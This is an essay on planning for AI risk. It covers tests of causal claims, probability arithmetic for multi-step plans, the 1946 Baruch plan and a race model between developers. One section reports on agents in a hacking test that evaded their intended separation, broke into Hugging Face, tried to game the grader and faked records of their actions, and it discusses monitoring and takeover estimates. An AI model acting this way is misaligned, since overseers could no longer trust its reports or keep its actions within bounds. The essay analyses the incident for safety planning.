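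Holtzendorff was most precise about whatever was easiest to count. His assumption that American soldiers would arrive too late also depended on the link that failed, because it could hold only if the war ended on schedule. AI plans are prone to the same mistake, because a laboratory can count the safety papers it publishes and the tests its models pass much more easily than it can find out whether the papers or the tests change what other companies do.

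### Seven tests of a causal claim

Jakobsen took the seven earlier questions from checklists that social scientists use. The questions work best on a single causal link. For example, many AI plans depend on published safety research causing rival companies to adopt it.

The obvious example in favour of the claim is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then steers the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes RLHF as a default part of training for many language models. Whether it supports the claim depends on the answers to Jakobsen's questions.

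1. Direction: does publication lead to adoption, or the reverse? A company may publish a method because it has already decided to use it and sees that others are heading the same way. Records of when each company made its decision would be better evidence than the dates of papers.
2. Frequency: does it happen often? One famous success isn't enough, and a fair count would include published methods that rivals ignored. Some are harder to adopt than others. In AI debate, proposed in 2018, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and Dung and Mai think this fits less easily into today's training process than RLHF does.
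3. Mechanism: what happens in between? A rival's researchers would have to read the work and reproduce it, and its managers would have to assign staff and computing power. Jakobsen uses this test on John Mearsheimer's argument that NATO expansion caused Russia to use force in Ukraine in 2014. The argument implies that Russia had to act then to keep Ukraine out of NATO, but Ukrainian membership was not imminent, and Jakobsen finds no record of Russian leaders voicing that fear before they acted.
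4. Plausibility: is there a coherent reason to expect it? Copying is usually cheaper than inventing, and companies do not want dangerous products. On the other side is what researchers call the safety tax, the cost in money or performance of making a system safe. The higher it is, the more a company gains by not paying.
5. Omitted variables: could something else explain both? RLHF also made models better at following instructions, at moderate cost. Companies might have published and adopted it even if it had done nothing for safety.
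6. Strength: is publication necessary? Rivals could invent the method themselves, hire people who know it or adopt it because a law requires them to. Jakobsen advises looking for evidence against a claim, because a determined search through history will confirm almost anything plausible.
7. Time: did the cause come first, and how long before? The papers that Dung and Mai cite for RLHF date from 2017 and 2022. A lot else changed in AI during those five years, and a longer gap leaves room for more explanations.

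The fifth question raises the most serious problem. Jakobsen faces a similar one with the claim that NATO made Central and Eastern Europe stable, since many of the same countries also joined the European Union. He addresses it by comparing countries that joined only one of the two with those that joined both or neither. The equivalent for safety research is to compare published methods that improve a product with methods that only make it safer. If rivals adopt the first kind and not the second, then commercial value drives adoption and publication only makes the method available.

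The adoption of RLHF is therefore evidence only that rivals adopt published safety research when it is cheap and improves their products. A plan that needs rivals to adopt an expensive method must give them another reason to do so.

### The arithmetic of steps and safeguards

Even when every step passes such tests, a plan with many steps can still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose a plan needs eight independent steps to succeed, each with an 80% chance. Its overall chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Adding a second route to a step improves the odds. If two independent routes each work 80% of the time, both fail only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the step succeeds 96% of the time.

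| Plan | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Eight steps at 90% each | 43% |
| Eight steps at 80% each | 17% |
| Eight steps at 80%, with a second route for one of them | 20% |
| Eight steps at 80%, with a second route for every step | 72% |

Adding a backup for one step barely helps a plan that has seven other weak points. The plan would be much more likely to succeed with backups at every step, but few real plans could include that many.

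A system with several safeguards fails only when they all fail. Engineers call this use of multiple safeguards defence in depth. It is standard practice in nuclear power, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both adopted the term. Dung and Mai illustrate its appeal with ten hypothetical safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the ten together still fail 10% of the time, the same as one safeguard alone.

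Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But suppose half of each one's failures come from a shared cause that occurs 5% of the time and defeats both. In the other 95% of cases, each must fail about 5.3% of the time to bring its total to 10%. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or just over 5%, which is more than five times the chance if they were independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more safeguards with the same weakness would never bring it below 5%.

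Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven general conditions under which they might fail, to see how much their failures overlap. One condition is a sudden jump in AI capability, which could make several methods fail at once. Another is unwillingness to pay the safety tax, since a company in a hurry may drop more than one costly precaution. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many failure modes but also differ in useful ways. Their analysis is theoretical, and there is no record of catastrophic failures to check it against. Still, because of how failure probabilities combine, they advise that researchers should often prefer a weaker method that fails in different circumstances to a stronger one that fails together with the rest.

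A plan with several necessary steps can be more likely to succeed if the steps share a cause. Eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, have about a 17% chance of all succeeding. If all eight depended on a single fact, such as whether governments took the danger seriously, they would succeed or fail together, and the plan would have an 80% chance.

### Two opposite mistakes

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. In experiments with gambles, they seem to start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps. A plan with eight steps, each 90% likely to succeed, can seem 90% likely to succeed overall when its chance is actually below 50%. Many AI plans, including Google DeepMind's, depend on a series of conditions, so their chances are easy to overestimate in the same way.

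Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned in 2016 about the reverse error, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies out to a little under 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

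Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate the probability of each stage from the world as it is today, instead of assuming that every earlier stage has already succeeded. After winning four stages, for example, Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had pictured. People also forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Finally, they avoid extreme probabilities such as 98%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look impossible, and a sceptic has an incentive to do so.

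Estimating each step's chance without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded can greatly understate a plan's chance of success. Suppose the first of eight steps has an 80% chance, and its success would be strong enough evidence about the world to raise each later step's chance to 95%. The plan then has a 56% chance of success, compared with 17% if every step stays at 80%. Similarly, even if today's rival governments seem as unlikely to enforce a treaty limiting AI as to sign one, governments that had signed and ratified it would be more worried about AI, and so more likely to enforce it.

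Yudkowsky advises against ever reasoning this way. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied on the blog jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, that his estimates assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he knew of no other route worth counting. He thought that listing steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate what a project will take. Businesses also use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and Kaufman says it works better than guessing the total. He conceded part of the criticism, because his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing.

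The business example supports AI plans less than it appears to, because a shop can watch thousands of customers go through each step, while nobody has watched even one civilisation go through the steps of an AI plan. But listing the steps is useful even if nobody trusts the product of their probabilities. Helfferich found the steps in Holtzendorff's chain that had the least evidence and explained why they might fail, without multiplying anything.

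Someone who wants a number can guard against both errors by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, merging steps that depend on the same fact, and adding the probability of success by other routes. They can then compare the result with a direct guess at the whole. If the two are far apart, at least one is wrong, and they will probably learn more from finding out which than from either figure. The list's author also matters, because supporters of a plan are tempted to merge doubtful steps and critics are tempted to split them.

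### Effects beyond the first

Some military planners once hoped to do much better than this with a doctrine called effects-based operations, in which they chose targets for the effects that striking them would have on the enemy as a whole. According to Jakobsen, the early versions expected planners to predict the "full range of direct, indirect, and cascading effects" of their actions. General James Mattis, later US secretary of defence, objected in 2008 that every battlefield has an infinite number of variables, so it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict an action's outcome. Jakobsen reports that most people now accept that the early ambition was hopeless. The US Air Force still uses a modest version because it finds the causal reasoning useful for planning missions, even without the promise of prediction.

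As this history would suggest, Holtzendorff's forecasts were worse for effects further along the causal chain. He accurately predicted the sinking of ships, which was a direct effect of sending out submarines. He was wrong about hunger in Britain, an indirect effect, because people responded to the shortage. Surrender was another step removed and would have depended on British politics.

Jakobsen's rule against predicting beyond first-order effects would, taken literally, forbid almost every plan for AI, because the outcomes that matter are many steps away from anything anyone can do this year. Meiser is more permissive. Acting directly on a problem has more predictable results, because it doesn't rely on one effect to cause another, but it gives less leverage. Social distancing slowed the spread of Covid-19 directly but badly harmed schools and the economy, and vaccines later achieved more.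 The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War, was meant to weaken communism by reducing hunger and poverty, and Meiser thinks it arguably set off a cascade of benefits that no narrower programme could have achieved. A similar hope of removing the root causes of terrorism was part of the reasoning behind the invasion of Iraq.

In AI, shutting down a dangerous training run would be direct action, whereas publishing research in the hope of changing an industry relies on a cascade of later events. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which cascades will work, which is a reason to prefer plans with few links, even if they take a long time. Kennan's theory of containment covered more than forty years, but it rested on one broad claim about which system would outlast the other and did not require particular events to happen on schedule.

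If a plan can't avoid having many links, the later ones are best treated as reasons for choosing the next step, and revised once its results are in. The planners should also ask what that next step would be worth if everything after it failed. Germany's first step made an enemy of the United States whether or not Britain gave in, and Helfferich had told a parliamentary committee in October 1916 that if Germany played this card and it did not work, "then we are lost". If researchers develop a safety method that no rival adopts, they have wasted some money and talent but can try something else. A government that races to build superintelligence first, trusting that it will find a way to control the system in time, may not get a second attempt.

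## The actors and what would make each of them play their part

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs in stages if other countries would leave the dangerous uses of atomic energy to an international agency. The plan set out the agency's powers in detail, but it could not work without the Soviet Union, and it gave the Soviet leadership too little reason to accept.

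### Who would control the atom

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to involve the Soviet Union in international control before the atomic bomb was built. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and suggested to both that the United States tell the Soviet government about the bomb project and open negotiations. He warned that an arms race would follow otherwise. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these years that looks for lessons for AI, reports that Bohr came away from his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but had mainly made the president think he might be a security risk. Bohr had seen who would have to agree, but his memorandum did not explain how international control would operate.

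The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a plan that did not need Soviet agreement. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, an essay from shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he suggested that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere outside a close American alliance. He accepted that this might mean fighting, but wrote that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". Albert Einstein called the idea preventive war and rejected it. The plan also needed American voters and soldiers to start another war just after the worst one in history, and Russell gave them little reason to.

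The American government chose negotiation. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, delivered a plan written by a board of consultants. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and Robert Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspections alone could not keep countries from building bombs, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium and other bomb materials and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could keep their power stations and peaceful research, using the Authority's fuel under its inspection.

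The consultants did consider countries' motives. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far behind if the scheme collapsed. But the United States would keep making bombs until the Authority existed, and the report didn't specify what would happen to existing bombs. The report also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel to make it useless for weapons, which turned out to be impossible. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the planners left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. The foreword to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) calls the document "a place to begin".

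President Truman gave the job of presenting it to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Baruch made three changes that mattered:

- Violators would face certain punishment, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto it.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
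- Private companies, and not the Authority, would mine and refine uranium.

Baruch defended the first change most fiercely, although it probably mattered least. Critics such as Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The second change did more damage. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

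Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko answered with a plan that, like Baruch's, asked the other side to take the first irreversible step. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their existing ones within three months, which at the time meant that the United States would disarm. Compliance checks would come later, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

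At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a report from the time that presents the vote as an achievement, because nobody voted against and the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. In practice the abstentions worked as a veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. This surprised most American planners, although the government's science advisers had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

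### Why Stalin had no reason to accept

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better-run negotiation would have succeeded. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to him like a threat to the Soviet state. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

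American support was not much firmer. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe, and few looked more than a decade ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Officials who expected to keep the monopoly for many years had little reason to trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

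A more hopeful view comes from a former scientific adviser to the French delegation, who recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union made a proposal in 1947 very like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. He thought such a treaty could have slowed the arms race considerably, or even prevented it, if every country had joined. It's hard to know whether Stalin would have kept to one. Still, the episode suggests that at least some of the difficulty lay in what the United States had offered.

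The failed negotiation over the 1946 Baruch plan suggests a way to examine other plans, though one case can't prove a general rule. For each party whose cooperation a plan needs, we can compare what its leaders think it would get by cooperating and by refusing. Baruch promised swift punishment for countries that joined and then cheated, but this gave Stalin no reason to join.

### The parties to an AI plan

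Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. A plan for AI therefore depends on more parties, many of which do not take orders from a government.

| Actor | What a plan may need from it | What it gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | delay a model that they cannot show to be safe, and report failures | customers, investment and a chance to be first |
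| Their staff | do the safety work, and speak up when the company breaks its promises | their jobs, their shares and their influence inside the company |
| Investors | accept higher costs and later profits | better returns from a faster company |
| US government | bind every American developer, and offer China terms it could accept | a military and economic lead, and no fight with a powerful industry |
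| Chinese government | impose matching limits, and let outsiders check them | a chance to catch up, and its secrets |
| Other states | enforce the same limits, and turn away developers trying to escape them | investment, and AI that they control themselves |
| Chip makers | restrict sales and help to track chips | revenue |
| Outside evaluators | publish bad news about a company | good relations with the company, and access next time |
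| The public | put up with the costs, and keep caring after the headlines fade | better and cheaper AI products now |

Each row is a simplification, because the people within a government or company rarely all agree. In 1945 and 1946 the State Department, Congress, the armed services and advisers competed to control American atomic policy. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, complained that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". An AI plan that depends on "the United States" agreeing to something should specify which officials would have to agree, and whether their successors would keep the agreement.

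Technical staff can have influence out of proportion to their numbers. The scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb formed organisations to campaign for international control, and their new fame got them a hearing in the press and in government. But in the same months Congress was debating who should run atomic energy within the United States, and the scientists put much of their effort into that fight. AI researchers who want to affect policy could also end up spending their time on a more immediate domestic dispute.

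Public support helped the 1946 plan onto the agenda, but it rested partly on a mistake. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if it leaked. Scientists mostly failed to convince them that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was the industrial effort. People who believed in the secret saw sharing information as giving the bomb away, so the belief worked against the plan the scientists supported. AI plans face an additional difficulty. Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, but the public may see nothing comparable from AI before it is too late to act.

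The other states in the table are easy to forget when two countries dominate. Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. An agreement between the two leading countries could slow a race and still leave a third with a reason to start its own program.

The uranium trade offers a rough parallel for chip makers. The United States secretly tried to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium, and Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use the poor ore it had. Soviet engineers had a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Restricting a scarce input can delay others, but it gives everybody who lacks it a reason to find a substitute.

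Some recent plans name their actors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading companies, and has committed it to the first step whether or not others follow. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help. He also argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. That is a good reason for Washington to agree, but the Chinese government would need a different one. The obvious one is that a catastrophe would harm China too, and a simple model shows when that would be enough.

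### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to go slowly or race. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets L, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case both get 0. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. A lone racer wins 90% of the time. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

If losing is worth nothing, a lone racer's average payoff is the 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe times the 90% chance of winning, or 0.72. If losing is worth 0.8, the racer also gains from its 10% chance of coming second, and the average is 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.784. The other payoffs follow the same way.

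| Loser's payoff | A developer's own choice | If the rival goes slowly | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | go slowly | 0.475 | 0.08 |
| L = 0 | race | **0.72** | **0.35** |
| L = 0.8 | go slowly | **0.855** | **0.656** |
| L = 0.8 | race | 0.784 | 0.63 |

When L is 0, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and average 0.35 each, although each would have averaged 0.475 if both had gone slowly. Raising L to 0.8 makes losing less bad without changing the dangers of racing, and going slowly is then better whatever the rival does.

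Racing is always better for a developer when L is below about 0.62, and going slowly is always better when L is above about 0.73. In between, each developer does best by copying the other, so both would go slowly if they trusted each other and race if they didn't. Checks such as chip tracking would help most in this range, because each side only needs confidence about what the other is doing. Below that range, a developer would do better by racing even if it could see its rival going slowly, so an agreement would also need penalties.

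Greater fear of catastrophe can also change the result, but with L at 0, a developer facing a slow rival would prefer to race until the risk from doing so passed 47%. This is because an L of 0 means the developer considers losing as bad as a catastrophe. Few company executives would say that about coming second in a market, but a government might come close to believing it if it expected the winner to use superintelligence to dominate or overthrow it.

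A plan can therefore improve its chances by making defeat less terrible, for example with a believable promise to share the benefits of AI or to leave other governments in place. The "strategic balance" of 1946 was an attempt at this. Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, think superpower relations in 1946 were much closer to zero-sum than great-power relations in their own time, which would make L higher for AI. They also see a difference in the other direction, which is that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power.

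The game assumes that two developers start level and choose once. Real developers can slow down a little, watch what happens and respond, which sometimes makes cooperation easier, but one that is behind may see racing as its only hope. Real developers also disagree about the risk, and the more optimistic one may race even when the payoffs in the table make racing the worse choice. The game also gives no move to people who own no share in either developer but would die in a catastrophe.

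*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyses a more general race in which any number of teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. Their measure of "enmity" between teams is 1 minus the L used here. They find that more enmity makes disaster more likely, and that adding teams can too. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that cutting corners might put it ahead. Inspectors would therefore have to be careful about what they revealed. They can reassure a developer by confirming that a rival has kept to a limit, but might not if they also reveal exactly how far ahead the rival is.

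### Whether AI systems are actors too

The table of actors has no row for AI systems. This looks like an omission, given how some of OpenAI's models behaved in July 2026.

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by having tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks with computer tools) try to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness that the agents had to use could not lead to the data. OpenAI later invited two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate through an internal server, where they posted more than 70,000 messages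 and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the hidden data without doing the hacking. But they had read the paper that introduced the test, and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. Agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and they seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

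One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked records of what an agent had done, although every case they found was a small trial.

One can read this as the work of an opponent. The agents formed a theory of how their examiners would judge them and set out to corrupt the evidence. Amodei calls them "a fanatically devoted collective" and argues that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei estimates that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented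 dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

Much of the evidence also fits a faulty product used carelessly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" but traces it to ordinary causes. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating. OpenAI had also left off safeguards that protect its public products, and it later found that the ChatGPT set-up could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. It did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests, although it did in much of its other work. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning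 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

The message board supports both readings. OpenAI unknowingly wiped an early version when it rebuilt the server in July, and within days agents were using a new one, which looks like an opponent regrouping. But the agent that started the main board did not know that another was already running. It found the method independently while looking for a way to cheat, which looks more like the same defect occurring twice.

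For a planner, the difference between an opponent and a defect is that an opponent adapts to the plan. The agents did adapt, but to a grader. In the cases the investigators saw, when agents reasoned about faking their records, the intended target was the automated scorer, not people. Neither account shows a lasting aim of gaining power over humans. This is still a concern for any plan that relies on tests to find out whether AI is safe, because an AI trying only to pass a test can corrupt it without being hostile to people.

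The evidence can't settle how much worse the agents might have behaved, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to examine that question. They also agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the model mainly responsible. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public, although the investigators report that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing this, but it is the incentive listed in the evaluators' row of the table, and it was present in the most important investigation of its kind so far. In a LessWrong discussion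 of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call such an arrangement independent, and that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

The investigators also needed the cooperation of AI agents. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they gave much of the analysis to these agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a smaller part in the incident. In one case the AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, though the investigators found no sign that the reviewer had done this on purpose.

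AI systems are actors in any plan that gives them work people cannot fully check. Such a plan depends on them to do the work honestly and not tamper with evidence about themselves. By not cooperating, they gain whatever their training has taught them to pursue, which in July 2026 was a passing grade. A plan to stop building such systems depends less on their cooperation, at least if it starts early enough.

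Planners have reason to doubt that some AIs will restrain the others. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and one reasoned that it was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

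## Assumptions, and what to do if they prove false

What companies and governments will do depends partly on how AI develops, and planners disagree about that. They mostly differ in their assumptions about four things: how hard alignment is, how soon superintelligence could arrive, how fast capability would grow near that point, and how much political will exists (what governments and companies would give up for safety). A well-reasoned plan can fail because one of its assumptions about these is false.

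### How hard alignment is

Anthropic considers three cases, which Convergence Analysis uses to illustrate planning under uncertainty. In the optimistic case, better safety techniques let developers train beneficial systems and show that they are safe. In the intermediate case, those techniques may prevent a catastrophe. In the pessimistic case, the techniques fail, and researchers can help most by convincingly demonstrating the failure to everyone else.

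A plan to train a system, test it and correct its faults can work only if one of the first two cases holds and the faults show up while the system is too weak to hide them or do much damage. A halt makes most sense in the pessimistic case. If alignment is easy, stopping AI development means giving up its benefits for much less extra safety.

The evidence so far comes from systems weaker than those that most worry planners. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes today's AIs as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were a bad case of this misalignment, since they worked long and skilfully towards a goal that OpenAI had not intended. Alexander thinks alignment may get worse as systems improve, because they will be better at scheming (pursuing hidden aims while seeming obedient) and will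 face more situations unlike their training.

Nate Soares of MIRI goes much further, saying in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything remotely like modern methods. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower claim that companies are not on track to align even an AI that could replace their own researchers. Nobody has such a system to test, so planners can't rule out any of Anthropic's three cases. Relying on the optimistic one would still be rash.

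### How soon superintelligence could arrive

METR spent 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), became the most influential evidence on timelines that year. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

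Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company in 2027 would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

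These forecasts depend heavily on an uncertain measurement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. For a 1.4-fold speed-up, that factor is 1.4^0.8, or only about 1.3. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

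Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but then became less comfortable with them. METR's team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments probably explains some of it.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts barely changed in August, then jumped in November.

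Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

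A plan that needs ten years of research can work only if superintelligence is at least ten years away or someone delays it until then. On this evidence, planners should not assume it is that far away.

### How fast capability would grow near that point

The takeoff, meaning the growth from AI that can do AI research to superintelligence, might take months or many years. A plan to monitor systems as they improve and fix problems as they appear needs a slow takeoff. If a plan relies on one developer getting far enough ahead to protect everyone else, it needs a fast takeoff or a very large lead.

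In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Systems that outdo experts in other fields may need data from those fields, which could take a long time to collect. The need to train new systems is also a reason to expect some delay. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its model to assume that developers must do this training before they benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

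Takeoff speed also affects how much a lead is worth. The same August update put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones. If the leader paused while its rival's research ran at twice the usual speed, the rival would catch up in about three and a half months. It might catch up sooner, because Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

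### How much political will exists

A treaty between the United States and China needs political will in both governments, whereas a company's pause needs it mainly from that company's leaders. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), an essay on strategy, expects trust between countries to be at its lowest in a generation while companies develop human-level AI. It also cites the US Department of War's conflict with Anthropic as a reason to doubt government-led plans. When Mowshowitz collected reactions to the AI 2040 plan, the loudest objection was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no need to slow down.

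Opinion among people close to the technology has moved the other way. Amodei has called for coordinated pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Governments can also surprise people. Mowshowitz says the American response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. So far these are mostly calls for action, but a plan for an international agreement needs commitments.

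The four assumptions also affect one another. In the AI 2040 scenario, the US government acts in 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI, but several of the plan's authors now expect automated researchers in 2027. A forecast of political will that was reasonable in July could therefore, by November, imply that the government will act two years too late.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, treats political will as the assumption that determines the rest of the plan. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four levels of will, each with a matching plan, and adds a Plan E for when there is less will than at any of those levels. More will provides more lead time, the time available for safety work before a rival reaches the same capability.

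| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Lead time | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | countries cooperating closely | about ten years | invest heavily in safety and raise capability slowly |
| B | the US government | one to three years | a focused safety effort |
| C | the leading AI company | two to nine months | urgent alignment work, then a quick and "janky" handoff to AI |
| D | a small team with little support in its company | little it can rely on | use limited computing power to get safety research out of AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
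| E | almost nobody | none | try to create political will |

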